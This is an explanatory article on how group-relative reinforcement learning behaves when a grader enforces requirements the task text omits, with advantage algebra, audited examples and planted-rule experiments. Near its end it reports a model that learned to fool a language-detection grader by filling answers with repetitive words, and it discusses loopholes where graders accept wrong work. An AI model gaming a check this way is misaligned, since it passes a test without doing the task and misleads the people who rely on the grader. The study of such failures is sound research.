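# What group-relative reinforcement learning rewards when a grader enforces a requirement the task never states

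## How group-relative training works, and what an unstated requirement is

Group-relative reinforcement learning trains language models on tasks that a computer program can score. The model attempts each task several times, and the program scores each attempt. The training algorithm then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the original version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and applied it to mathematics problems. Researchers have since used it to train agents, which are models that run commands, edit files and call other software over many steps. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) calls GRPO the predominant algorithm in recent research on training agents. *MiMo-V2.6* (October 2026), a report on a series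 of agent models, uses GRPO to set baselines on the training environments that the developers released.

Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at the startups that sell them training tasks, describe a task in such training as a prompt, which gives the model an objective, and a grader, which determines whether the model met it. The task sits in an environment, which consists of the files, the software and the actions available to the model. A rollout is one complete attempt, from reading the prompt to the last action. For coding work, the grader is usually a suite of unit tests, short programs that each check one property of the result. The reward is often 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

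The model does not see the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from 12 open-source Python repositories. The model gets the issue text and the code from before the fix, and its change succeeds only if all the tests pass afterwards. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, copies the tests onto the agent's machine only after the agent has run, according to Terminal-Bench's *Tasks*. Hiding the tests keeps an agent from tailoring its output to them instead of doing the work, but it also means that the model must guess anything the tests require and the task text leaves out.

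### One GRPO update

The algorithm begins by sampling a group of rollouts for the same task from the current model. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question; *DAPO* (2025), which describes a later variant of the method, used 16. The sampling is random, so the rollouts differ although the prompt is identical. The grader then turns each rollout into a reward, which gives a list r of rewards r_1 to r_G for a group of size G. From every reward the algorithm subtracts the group's mean, and it divides the result by the group's standard deviation:

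A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

A_i is the group-relative advantage of rollout i. If two of four rollouts pass, the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each pass gets +1 and each failure gets −1. Scoring failures as −1 instead of 0, as *DAPO* does, gives the same advantages, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation remove any offset and scale.

GRPO's predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), compares each rollout's reward with a prediction from a second network, which learns to predict the reward and is typically about as large as the model itself. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, which saves the memory and computation that the second network would need. A rollout's advantage therefore depends on the other rollouts in its group. The same correct solution gets a large advantage if the others fail and no advantage if they all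 pass.

The last step is the update, which applies the rollout's advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model wrote. For agents, *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) specifies that its own GRPO baseline includes the reasoning and tool calls as well as the final answer. Text returned by the tools is excluded because the model did not write it. If a rollout of forty sound steps fails because of one misnamed field, all forty steps get the same negative advantage as the field name. This does less harm than it seems to, because the advantages in a group sum to zero, so a habit common to all the rollouts is pushed up roughly as much as down. The update therefore mainly affects behaviors that differ between the rollouts that passed and the ones that failed.

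Clipping also limits how far one round can move the model. For each token, the algorithm computes the ratio between its probability under the updated model and its probability under the model that produced the rollout, then clips that ratio to a band around 1, commonly 0.8 to 1.2. *DAPO* points out that a token with a starting probability of 0.01 can therefore rise only to 0.012, while the upper limit has no effect on one that starts at 0.9. An unusual spelling that earns the reward therefore becomes more likely only slowly at first, though the gains compound over later rounds. *DAPO* raises the upper limit to 1.28 so that unlikely tokens can rise faster. The original method also penalises the model for drifting away from a fixed reference copy, but *DAPO* drops this penalty.

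If all the rollouts in a group get the same reward, whether they all passed or all failed, every r_i equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from such a zero-advantage group. *Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 35% of queries produced zero-advantage groups in training runs with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. By the paper's formula, a trainer who wants a full batch of useful groups at that rate must sample about 1.5 times as many queries.

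*DAPO* deals with the problem through dynamic sampling. The trainer samples more tasks than it needs and discards every group in which all rollouts passed or all failed, until the batch contains only mixed groups. This was the last of *DAPO*'s additions, and it raised the score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 42 to 50. Zhang and colleagues object that the discarded rollouts still take computation to generate. The filter also doesn't account for why a group failed, so it removes a task with a faulty grader when every rollout fails but keeps it when some pass.

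*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes Dr. GRPO, a variant that removes two divisions from the original objective. The first, by the group's standard deviation, gives extra weight to tasks that nearly all rollouts pass or nearly all fail. The second, by the length of each rollout, reduces the penalty per token on long failures. Dr. GRPO still subtracts the group's mean reward.

None of these variants checks whether the reward is correct. *DeepSeekMath* acknowledges that the existing methods "fully TRUST the signal of the reward function", and it notes that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a carefully annotated data set of mathematical reasoning.

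### What makes a requirement hidden

A hidden convention is a requirement that the grader enforces but that the task text neither states nor allows the model to infer reliably, such as a function name, the key of a field in a data file or an output format. In a typical case from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the issue asks for type hints to appear in the diagrams that the tool draws. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the human developer wrote as part of the fix and which the issue never mentions. A solution that draws the diagrams correctly but names the function differently fails with an import error. OpenAI notes that some models might think of creating such a function, but nothing in the problem requires that name.

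The unstated requirement can also be a behaviour. Another SWE-bench task describes one fault in a function of the algebra library SymPy, but its tests come from a code change that repaired three. OpenAI's models often fixed the described fault but failed on the other two. In both cases the grader produces a false negative, because it rejects work that meets the stated requirements.

How often a convention recurs matters for training. The name `get_annotation` is a one-off convention, useful in only one task. A rule that every answer in a large collection must end in a certain format is a shared convention. A model can learn it once and apply it throughout the collection, even if no prompt states it.

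Benchmark builders treat hidden conventions as defects. According to Terminal-Bench's documentation, authors should specify in the task description any filenames or variables that the tests refer to. Reviewers of the human-verified part of *TerminalWorld* (2026), another set of command-line tasks, check that the instruction states every constraint in the tests. Unstated requirements still need to be distinguished from several other situations that lead to similar failures or involve the same secrecy.

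A task with a hidden convention is most easily confused with a hard task, because the rewards look the same. Two quantities help to distinguish them. The solve rate, s, is the probability that a rollout does what the task text asks, and the match rate, c, is the probability that it satisfies the hidden convention. A hard task has a low s, whereas a task with a hidden convention may have an s close to 1 and still fail nearly every rollout because c is low. Bercovich makes the same distinction in *What Makes a Good Terminal Bench Task*, arguing that difficulty should come from the problem and that a task loses value when it is hard because of a fussy output format or assumptions that only its author knows. Pass rates alone do not show which kind of difficulty a task has. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted any task they would train on to have a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or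 one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. A task meets that threshold if every rollout solves it but only one in fifty happens to write the required field name.

*Relic* (2026) distinguishes hidden tests from hidden requirements: "test instances may be hidden, but task requirements should not be". If the specification requires correct handling of all valid JSON (a text format that stores data as named fields), then a JSON file the model has never seen is a fair test. If the specification asks for JSON and CSV and the grader also requires YAML, a third format, the grader has added a requirement. *Relic* applies the same rule to wording. A task that asks for an error log does not justify a test that accepts only one exact, unpublished log message.

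Some requirements are missing from the prompt but can be inferred from the surrounding code. A programmer who joins a project does not expect written instructions on how to name functions, because the neighbouring files show the convention. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the later benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, therefore counts a prompt as underspecified only if the requirements it omits are "not reasonably inferable". The auditors gave their investigating agents access to each task's repository so that the agents could check whether nearby code resolved an ambiguity. This is the least precise part of the definition, because inferability is a matter of degree and depends on who is inferring. Two careful reviewers may classify the same task differently, and one model may easily guess a convention that another misses.

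The opposite fault is a loophole, where the grader checks too little and wrong work passes. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) gives an example from its audit of training environments. The instruction asks for a C program that collects data from log files using several named mechanisms. The grader checks that a process with the right name is running, that the output files exist and that the totals are correct, so it would accept a program in any language that met those conditions. A loophole rewards rollouts that did not do the task. The same test suite can also have a hidden convention, which withholds reward from rollouts that did the task. Accordingly, OpenAI's standard for a good suite is that the tests should ignore unimportant implementation details and resist shortcuts.

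### An archiving script and four unstated strings

*SETA* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) documents a hidden convention in unusual detail, showing the instruction, tests, reference solution and results side by side. SETA is a system that generates command-line tasks for training agents. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, writes the tasks based on sources such as questions on programming forums.

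The task asks the agent for a shell script that packs each project in a directory into its own zip archive. The instruction is long and mostly precise. Its ten numbered items cover the configuration file, the exclusion of certain files, the treatment of symbolic links, a maximum archive size, checksums, a log and a trial mode that changes nothing. It also specifies exit codes and file names. Item 7 asks for a JSON report with a timestamp, counts of total, successfully archived and skipped projects, and a list of archives with name, size, file count, checksum and status, but it doesn't specify the key names or values.

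The tests read the report by exact strings. Shen and colleagues ran five rollouts with the model GPT-5.4. All five failed the same two tests, with identical errors, and most of them passed everything else. The mismatch lies in four places:

| Item in the report | What the tests require | What the rollouts wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Key for the number of successes | `archived_successfully` | `successfully_archived` |
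| Key for the number skipped | `skipped_oversized` | `skipped` |
| Status of an archive | `ok` | `success` or `archived` |
| Name of an archive | `cli-tool.zip` | `cli-tool` |

The first test requires all four strings, so a rollout that guessed only three would still fail. The second takes each archive's name from the report and looks for a file with that name in the archive directory. It looks for `cli-tool`, but the file is named `cli-tool.zip`, so the test fails even though the archive is there.

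The table shows that the five rollouts differ from the tests on the four fields but largely agree with one another. All five wrote the same thing on three of the fields, and they split between two words on the fourth. Shen and colleagues write that the rollouts independently made different choices, which could be misread as five different guesses. The rollouts come from one model and share its habits, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five strangers would be. But at least one of their choices has support in the instruction, which uses the phrase "successfully archived". The rollouts kept that word order in the key, while the tests reverse it. The tests also read a key called `total_projects`, which the instruction does not spell out either. Shen and colleagues do not list it among the mismatches, presumably because the phrase "total projects" makes the key easy to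 infer.

SETA had already checked the task. For every generated task, it requires that all tests fail when no work has been done and pass when the reference solution is in place. The archiving task met both conditions because one agent wrote the solution and the tests. The solution counts its successes in a field called `archived_successfully` and marks each archive `ok`, as the tests require. These checks establish that the solution and the tests agree, but they don't involve the instruction, which is the only guidance the model has during a rollout. The fault was found only when a separate model examined the failed rollouts.

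Human authors produce the same fault in the same way. In the pylint case, the developer's fix and the tests came from one code change, so the fix contains the function that the tests import. OpenAI observes that such tests can be too strict because developers wrote them to validate one specific change, not to judge any correct solution.

The SETA example shows what a group of rollouts looks like under a hidden convention, but not what training on such a group does, because the five rollouts came from an audit and GPT-5.4 was not the model being trained. Shen and colleagues did train two models with GRPO, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Their reward was also more forgiving, since it was the fraction of tests passed plus a bonus of 0.2 for passing all of them. With this reward, five rollouts that fail the same two tests all lose the same amount, so subtracting the group mean cancels the loss,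 and differences on the other tests can still provide a training signal.

Under a strict pass-or-fail reward, a task like this one has two possible outcomes. If no rollout in the group writes the four strings, every reward is 0 and the task contributes nothing to training. If a few rollouts happen to write them, GRPO reinforces those few and penalizes others that archived the projects equally well.

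## What the algebra predicts for groups that rarely match the convention

Elementary probability gives the frequency of these two outcomes and the effect of the second on the model. The two-factor model below is an original illustration, not a published result, although published theorems support several of its steps. It assumes that solving the task and matching the convention are independent events. The grader passes a rollout only if both occur, so the pass probability is the solve rate times the match rate:

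p = s · c

A model that solves a task in 60% of its rollouts and matches the convention in 5% passes with probability 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. That is just enough for those of Barber and Denain's interviewees who wanted a pass rate of 2–3%. Match rates can be far lower than 5% when a grader checks several strings at once. The tests for the archiving script require four strings. A model that picked each one independently with probability 1/5 would write all four in 1 of 625 rollouts.

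### How often a group provides a signal

The rollouts in a group are independent samples from the same model, so all G of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G and all pass with probability p^G. Every other group is mixed:

P(mixed) = 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

With p = 0.03 and a group of 16, the chance that all fail is 0.97^16, or about 61%. The chance that all pass is negligible, so about 39% of groups have a signal. About 30% of all groups contain exactly one pass, 7% contain two and 1% contain more.

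Larger groups help if the match rate is not too low. With the 64 rollouts per group that *DeepSeekMath* used, only 14% of groups would have no passing rollout. At a match rate of 0.1%, however, 96% of groups of 64 would have none.

The formula needs the pass rate of each individual task. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, used one average pass rate instead and found far more uniform groups in real data than the formula predicted. Differences in difficulty between tasks could produce this excess on their own.

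### What one pass does to the other fifteen rollouts

If k of G rollouts pass, the mean reward is k/G and the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. Putting these into the formula for the group-relative advantage gives

passing rollout: +√((G − k)/k)

failing rollout: −√(k/(G − k))

A lone pass among 16 rollouts therefore gets an advantage of √15, or +3.87, and each of the other fifteen gets −0.26. The probability that a failing rollout solved the task as stated is s(1 − c)/(1 − p), which is 0.57/0.97, or 59%. On average, about nine of the fifteen solved it and get the same penalty as the six that did not.

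| Kind of rollout | Average number in the group | Advantage of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved and matched | 1 | +3.87 | +3.87 |
| Solved, did not match | 8.8 | −0.26 | −2.28 |
| Matched, did not solve | 0.3 | −0.26 | −0.08 |
| Did neither | 5.9 | −0.26 | −1.52 |

The positive advantages in a group add up to √(k(G − k)), which for a group of 16 is 3.87 when one rollout passes and 8 when half do. Zhang and colleagues derive a bound on the size of the update that has the same shape and is also largest when half the rollouts pass. A group with a single pass therefore contributes less to learning than an evenly split one, and all of its positive advantage goes to one rollout.

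### Why matching gets a larger push than solving

To see what the model learns from such a group, suppose one parameter controls whether a rollout solves the task and another controls whether it matches the convention. Each parameter is a logit, the logarithm of the odds, which is log(s/(1 − s)) for solving and log(c/(1 − c)) for matching. A policy-gradient update changes the solving logit in proportion to a sum over all rollouts, where each rollout contributes its advantage times (1 − s) if it solved the task and times (−s) if it did not. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so the terms in s cancel, leaving the total advantage of the rollouts that solved the task. Similarly, the matching logit changes in proportion to the total advantage of the rollouts that matched.

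Both totals follow from the table. The rollouts that solved the task have a total of 3.87 − 2.28, or about 1.6, and those that matched have 3.87 − 0.08, or about 3.8. Matching gets about 2.4 times the push of solving. The same calculation for any number of passes gives

push on matching / push on solving = (1 − c)/(1 − s)

which is 0.95/0.4 in the example.

The ratio is the same for GRPO and every other method that weights a rollout according to its own pass or fail and the number of other passes in the group. This follows from an argument by Davis and Recht (2025) in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* For a fixed number of other passes, a rollout has one weight if it passes and another if it fails. The probabilities of all possible outputs sum to one, so their gradients sum to zero, and only the difference between the two weights matters. The expected update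 is that difference times the gradient of the pass probability. Averaging over the number of other passes changes the multiplier but not the direction. In the two-factor model, the gradient of p = s · c has the components p(1 − s) for the solving logit and p(1 − c) for the matching logit, and the multiplier cancels in their ratio.

The proof also covers rejection sampling, which trains only on passing rollouts. It never assigns a negative advantage to a correct solution, yet its expected update points in the same direction as GRPO's. Probabilities must sum to one, so making the matching solution more likely makes the others less likely, whether or not the algorithm penalizes them. Removing the −0.26 advantage would therefore not remove the preference for the convention.

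Rescaling the rewards would not help either, because the normalization cancels it, as Cai, Wang and colleagues point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025). If a trainer knew that the grader rejected 95% of correct solutions and multiplied the reward for each success by 20 to compensate, the advantages would stay the same.

The ratio describes a push on log-odds, not a change in percentage points. Suppose an update raises the solving logit by 0.05 and the matching logit by 0.12. The solve rate goes from 60% to about 61.2%, and the match rate from 5% to about 5.6%. The solve rate gains more points, but it grows by only 2% of its starting value while the match rate grows by 12%, so most of the increase in the pass rate comes from matching.

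### Does this reward guessing instead of solving?

As a description of the direction of training, "guessing instead of solving" is wrong. A rollout that guesses the convention without solving the task fails and gets −0.26 like any other failure. Solutions as a class gain, because the lone pass is itself a solution and its +3.87 outweighs the −2.28 spread over the rejected ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proves a parallel result for mathematics, where a correct chain of reasoning can still end in a wrong answer and a faulty one in a right answer. In a large group, the expected advantage of a correct chain is

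(1 − p_c)(α − β)/σ

where p_c is the share of correct chains, α and β are the probabilities that correct and incorrect chains lead to a right answer, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward. With a hidden convention, s takes the place of p_c, c takes the place of α, and β is zero because the grader never passes an unsolved task. The example gives 0.4 × 0.05/0.17, or about +0.12. The average correct solution is better off even though 95% of correct solutions lose.

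The description is more accurate about the amount of learning. If the task text stated the convention and every rollout followed it, the pass rate would be 60%, nearly every group would be mixed, and the average push on solving would be about eleven times as large. Without the division by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO, the push is proportional to the match rate, so leaving the convention unstated would reduce it twentyfold. GRPO makes up part of this reduction because rewards in a group with few passes have a small standard deviation, which gives each pass a large advantage. The reduction would be only about sevenfold in very large groups, but with 16 rollouts it is about elevenfold because many groups have no pass.

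The split also changes as the model improves, because the scarcer factor gets more of the push. A model that solves the task in 95% of rollouts but still matches the convention in only 5% gets 19 times as much push toward matching as toward solving. If all rollouts solve the task, their advantages sum to zero and all of the push goes to matching, since rewards then differ only by whether a rollout matches the convention. Training on tasks the model has already mastered therefore comes closest to rewarding only its guess at the convention.

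### When solving and matching are not independent

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) shows that the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, describes how any trait of a model's outputs changes in training. If the trait can be read off the output itself, the change in its average level equals its covariance with the factor by which the update multiplies each output's probability. A trait that tends to occur in reinforced outputs therefore becomes more common, whether or not it caused the reward. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026) proposes a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

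Every passing rollout both solves the task and matches the convention. Passing therefore has covariance p(1 − s) with solving and p(1 − c) with matching, whether or not the two traits are independent. The ratio of the second covariance to the first is still (1 − c)/(1 − s). Independence is needed only to set p equal to s · c. If matching rollouts are less likely than others to solve the task, p is lower than s · c and learning is slower, but passing still has a positive covariance with solving.

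The danger is that training can select against good traits that the grader does not require. A trait's covariance with passing is p times the difference between its frequency among passing rollouts and its frequency among all rollouts. This difference is negative when the convention conflicts with the trait. In the archiving task, for example, a rollout that takes its key from the instruction's wording fails. If 90% of rollouts kept the wording and none of the passing ones did, the covariance would be −0.9p, more than twice the size of the +0.4p for solving in the running example. Training would select against following the instruction's wording more strongly than it selected for solving the task.

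Soubki and colleagues observed a strong effect of this kind in a small experiment, though with a trait that training amplified. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic for 100 updates, using a group-relative method with eight responses per question. Prompts could contain an answer suggested by another person, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When at least half of the suggestions in training were right, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the evaluation. When 10% or 25% were right, or the prompts had no suggestions, it showed almost no such effect. At the end of training, the Price estimates differed from the measured changes by less than 0.033. The experiment used one very small model and an easily seen shortcut, so it supports the equation's accounting of changes better than any forecast of their size.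 The equation explains a change only after an update, and Soubki and colleagues say that it does not predict the rest of a training run.

### When they share parameters, and when credit covers every token

In a real network, the same weights affect both solving and matching, and training guarantees only that the product of the two rates, p, tends to rise. An update that raised the match rate by a fifth of its value and lowered the solve rate by a twentieth of its value would increase the pass rate by 14%. Such an update can occur if the changes that improve matching interfere with solving, and the larger the ratio (1 − c)/(1 − s), the less interference it takes. A net gain for solving is therefore only likely in a real network, whereas the two-factor model guarantees it. Learning to match could also improve solving, since a model that learns to read the neighbouring files to find a naming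 pattern may solve more tasks.

Spreading the advantage over all tokens adds noise. When one rollout in 16 passes, its choice of programming language, the order of its steps and the style of its comments all get +3.87 along with the field name that made the difference. A habit unrelated to passing is as likely to occur in a failing rollout as in the lone pass, so the positive and negative advantages it receives cancel over many groups. They don't cancel within a single group, where the lone pass carries half of the total absolute advantage. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) compare the effect to genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies in a small population, and calculate that the fluctuations shrink with the square root of the group size.

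The original GRPO also divides each rollout's contribution by its length, so the weights no longer depend on rewards alone and Davis and Recht's proof does not strictly apply. If the passing rollout is short, each of its tokens gets more weight. Clipping matters less for the direction of learning, since Rad and colleagues find that it does not change the average drift to leading order as long as the update steps are small.

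### A hidden convention as grader error

Rad and colleagues treat a faulty grader as a source of noise and ask whether the noise merely slows training or changes where it ends. They group a model's possible outputs for a task into a few recurring modes, such as standard ways of solving the problem, and study how probability moves among them. The quality of the grader enters through Youden's index, a measure from medical testing:

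J = TPR − FPR

TPR is the share of correct solutions that the grader accepts, and FPR is the share of wrong ones that it accepts. A perfect grader has J = 1, and a coin flip has J = 0. The gap between the average advantage of a correct solution and that of a wrong one is J/σ. If w is the probability of a wrong output and η the learning rate, w changes over time as

dw/dt = −η · (J/σ) · w²(1 − w)²

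in the case of one correct and one wrong mode. The sign of J decides the direction. With J above zero, wrong outputs die out. At zero nothing happens on average, and below zero the wrong outputs take over. By the same theory, noise with a positive J affects only the speed, which Rad and colleagues summarize as "rate, not fate".

They tested this on Python problems with Qwen2.5-3B and groups of eight, randomly flipping the verdicts of an accurate grader. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt. Training then made two passes through 10,239 problems.

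| Correct solutions rejected | Wrong solutions accepted | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

In Rad and colleagues' experiments, the model learned even when the grader rejected 70% of its correct solutions. The runs were too short to establish whether noisy and clean training reach the same final accuracy.

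When a task has a hidden convention, the grader accepts a correct solution with probability c and never accepts a wrong one, so J = c, which is 0.05 in the running example. A hidden convention alone therefore cannot make J negative. That would also require a loophole that lets wrong solutions pass more often than correct ones. Under Rad and colleagues' simple rule that training time grows as 1/J, a match rate of 5% makes training take twenty times as long as it would with J = 1.

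### What a single error rate leaves out

Because the grader in this experiment uses coin flips, it may reject a solution once and accept the same solution later. Nothing in the text distinguishes accepted solutions from rejected ones, so the model can't learn to avoid these rejections, and the noise can only average out. A grader that enforces a hidden convention rejects the same text every time, so the model can learn to match the convention. As the match rate rises during training, J rises too and the delay shrinks.

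The convention also determines which correct solution training favours. In Rad and colleagues' theory, if a grader rewards all correct modes equally, training ends up favouring whichever was most common at the start. A grader with a hidden convention rewards them unequally, so a field name that began at 5% can displace one that began at 90%. Such a grader is more accurately described as a perfect grader of a different task, to solve the problem and match the convention, than as a noisy grader of the stated one.

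Cai and colleagues show that when grading errors aren't random, a positive J doesn't guarantee "rate, not fate", the prediction that errors only slow learning. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics with a simulated grader that wrongly rejected 5% of correct answers in standard formats and 45% in others, such as decimals or answers without the expected box. It also accepted 20% of wrong answers. J was 0.75 for the standard formats and 0.35 for the rest, so the theory predicts slower learning. Instead, the average score on six benchmarks fell from 20.3 before training to 17.6 after it. Two corrections that adjust the update for estimated error rates raised the score to 31.2 and 31.9, so the model could learn in this setup. The experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The grader used a fixed calculation on the text, so the same wrong answers passed every time, and that may have done more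 damage than the format-dependent rejections.

Averages over tasks also hide differences between tasks. An average match rate of 30% could mean 30% on every task, in which case every task contributes to training. It could also mean that 30% of tasks have no hidden convention and the other 70% have one that no rollout ever meets, so those 70% would contribute nothing however long training went on. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports a similar problem for the opposite error, in test suites that accept faulty code. Its overall measurements looked harmless, as Rad and colleagues' theory predicts for a positive J, but close to half of the undeserved reward went to real bugs. That reward was concentrated in tasks that could have been identified in advance by examining them. The paper concludes that averages are "the wrong resolution" for checking the quality of rewards.

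### Why it matters how many tasks share the convention

If every task in a collection requires the same unstated output format, one matching parameter serves the whole collection, and every mixed group pushes it toward that format. With a match rate of 5% and a solve rate of 60%, a batch of 64 tasks contains about 25 mixed groups. As the match rate rises, more groups become mixed, and the push toward the format shrinks relative to the push toward solving, a ratio given by (1 − c)/(1 − s). Once the match rate exceeds the solve rate, solving gets the larger push. A shared convention should therefore only delay learning, and controlled experiments show this delay. After that, the grader scores correct solutions almost as if the prompt had stated the format.

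Training can reinforce the convention only if some rollout matches it. In the equations of Rad and colleagues, a mode with no initial probability never gains any, because the algorithm can only reinforce what it samples. Davis and Recht make the same point about all methods of this type. If the model never produces a passing answer and nobody supplies one, no weighting of the rollouts will help. A language model rarely assigns a string a probability of exactly zero, but a group of 16 rollouts will almost never include a string with a probability of one in a million.

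A one-off convention such as the name `get_annotation` can't be recovered this way, because the next task requires a different name. Only three things can produce a match.

In the simplest case, some rollouts write the required name by luck, at a rate set by the model's existing habits. Reinforcing them does not change the match rate on other tasks, so the rate stays the same over a large collection of one-off conventions.

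The model can memorize a name if training returns to the same task often enough. In a run that visits each task twice, as Rad and colleagues' did, a task with the running example's rates has a 62% chance of producing at least one mixed group. Even then, with the usual clipping limit of 1.2, the probability of a one-token name can rise only from 5% to about 6% in one round and 7.2% in two. Learning the name properly would take a dozen rounds or more, and it would not help the model on tasks outside the training set.

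Inference is the only one of the three that carries over to new tasks. The model may become better at predicting what a developer would have called a function from the wording of the issue, the style of the repository or the habits of test writers. This skill applies even though the names differ between tasks, so mixed groups from many tasks can reinforce it together. *Physics of RL*, a post that sets out a mathematical toy model, examines a competition of this kind between reasoning about the grader or the reward and skills specific to each environment. At one extreme, a model memorizes good actions for every training environment and never thinks about the reward. In the toy model, reasoning about the reward prevails as the number of environments grows, provided that it gives an advantage on average and transfers between environments at least as well as the local skills do. The post has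 no experiments, and its author calls several of the assumptions unrealistic. Still, it identifies what matters for one-off conventions, which is how far a lesson from one task carries over to the next. If the names are truly arbitrary, there is nothing to infer and the transfer is zero.

### What remains when every rollout fails

A group without a pass gives no push towards or away from anything its rollouts did, including the nine or so that solved the task. The update can still be non-zero because, as Xin notes, GRPO's usual penalty for drifting from the reference copy (the KL penalty) does not vanish when the advantages do. In a failed group it is the only term left, and it pulls the model back towards the reference. A collection full of unmatched conventions would then waste computation and also undo a little of what the model had learned from other tasks. Variants without the penalty,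 such as *DAPO*, avoid this pull.

The penalty also weakens the conclusion that noise affects only the speed of training. Rad and colleagues find that, with the penalty, training no longer drives wrong outputs to zero. It settles where the push from the reward balances the pull toward the reference model, and a weaker reward signal moves that point closer to the reference model. A one-off convention whose match rate stays at 5% therefore slows the model's progress on that task and lowers the level it finally reaches. For a shared convention, this effect fades as the match rate rises.

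Zhang and colleagues compared two versions of GRPO at several checkpoints in ordinary training and found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems that no rollout solved and the relative test score. A weaker model fails more problems, so the correlation does not show that groups with no passing rollout caused the lower scores. Their method, AERO, makes these groups produce a training signal by replacing the observed success rate with an estimate that is never zero. For 16 failures in 16 rollouts, the estimate is 1/18. Every reward is then below the baseline, so every rollout that AERO keeps from the group gets a negative advantage. If the rollouts failed because none of them met a hidden convention, AERO penalizes correct solutions, and the group has no passing solution to offset the penalty.

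## Experiments that plant or withhold a requirement on purpose

According to the algebra, a convention that many tasks share delays learning, whereas a convention specific to one task keeps wasting rollouts. Ordinary training runs test this poorly because nobody knows which rejected rollouts were correct. Two groups of researchers have therefore controlled the requirement directly. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted rules in a grader for arithmetic. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks*, trained a coding agent on pairs of instructions, one of which states a requirement that the other omits.

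### A format rule planted in an arithmetic grader

The tasks are sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 from Reasoning Gym, a library that generates reasoning problems. The prompt includes instructions to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box, but no other rule about format or language.

Egashira and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, with the DAPO variant of group-relative training. Each of the 500 steps used 64 new sums with four rollouts per sum. The planted grader set the reward for every rollout, and a correct grader also checked each answer, for measurement only. Both models initially got about 20% of the sums right, and the researchers chose the difficulty so that training with the correct grader would raise this to about 90%.

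Two versions of the grader applied opposite rules about `\[`, the LaTeX code that opens a displayed formula. Models trained with the correct grader often write this code. One version rejected correct answers that contained it, and the other rejected correct answers that lacked it. The prompt mentions neither rule, so both are hidden conventions. Other versions rejected correct answers at random or accepted wrong ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 500 new sums after training, regardless of format.

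| Grader used in training | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct grader | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects correct answers with the formula code | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects correct answers without the formula code | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
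| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Qwen lost almost nothing under either format rule. Neither did OLMo when it had to avoid the formula code, but it finished nine points lower when it had to use it. Egashira and colleagues say format-based rejection delays learning but leaves final performance similar, which fits three of these four runs. In the fourth, OLMo may have needed more than 500 steps to catch up, or the rule may have lowered the best performance it could reach. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, notes that OLMo also finished lower under random rejection. It also reports that mistaken rejections by a real rule-based grader left a model at 51.8, compared with 54.5 after repair. Describing the effect as only a delay is therefore fair for Qwen in this experiment but too optimistic as a general rule.

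The results help explain why Cai and colleagues' model got worse in training. Their grader both rejected correct answers and accepted wrong ones. In the arithmetic experiment, format-based rejection alone never pushed a model below its starting point, and adding it to a grader that accepted wrong answers changed little. The wrongly accepted answers are the likelier cause of the decline, although the models and tasks differ.

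### Correct answers that pass only if they are not in English

Egashira and colleagues also tried an extreme rule. A correct answer earned the reward only if langdetect, a program that identifies the language of a text, classified the response as a language other than English. The instructions for the sums were in English and the models normally answered in English, so at the start the grader rejected nearly 100% of correct answers.

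The rejection rate then fell quickly. Accuracy also rose, but later than under the format rules, because the models had to learn to avoid rejection before they could get much reward for correct arithmetic.

Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo filled its responses with repetitive English words, which caused langdetect to misclassify them. OLMo had learned to pass the check without following the rule. For a hidden convention, the match rate that matters in training is how often rollouts pass the grader's check, regardless of what its author intended.

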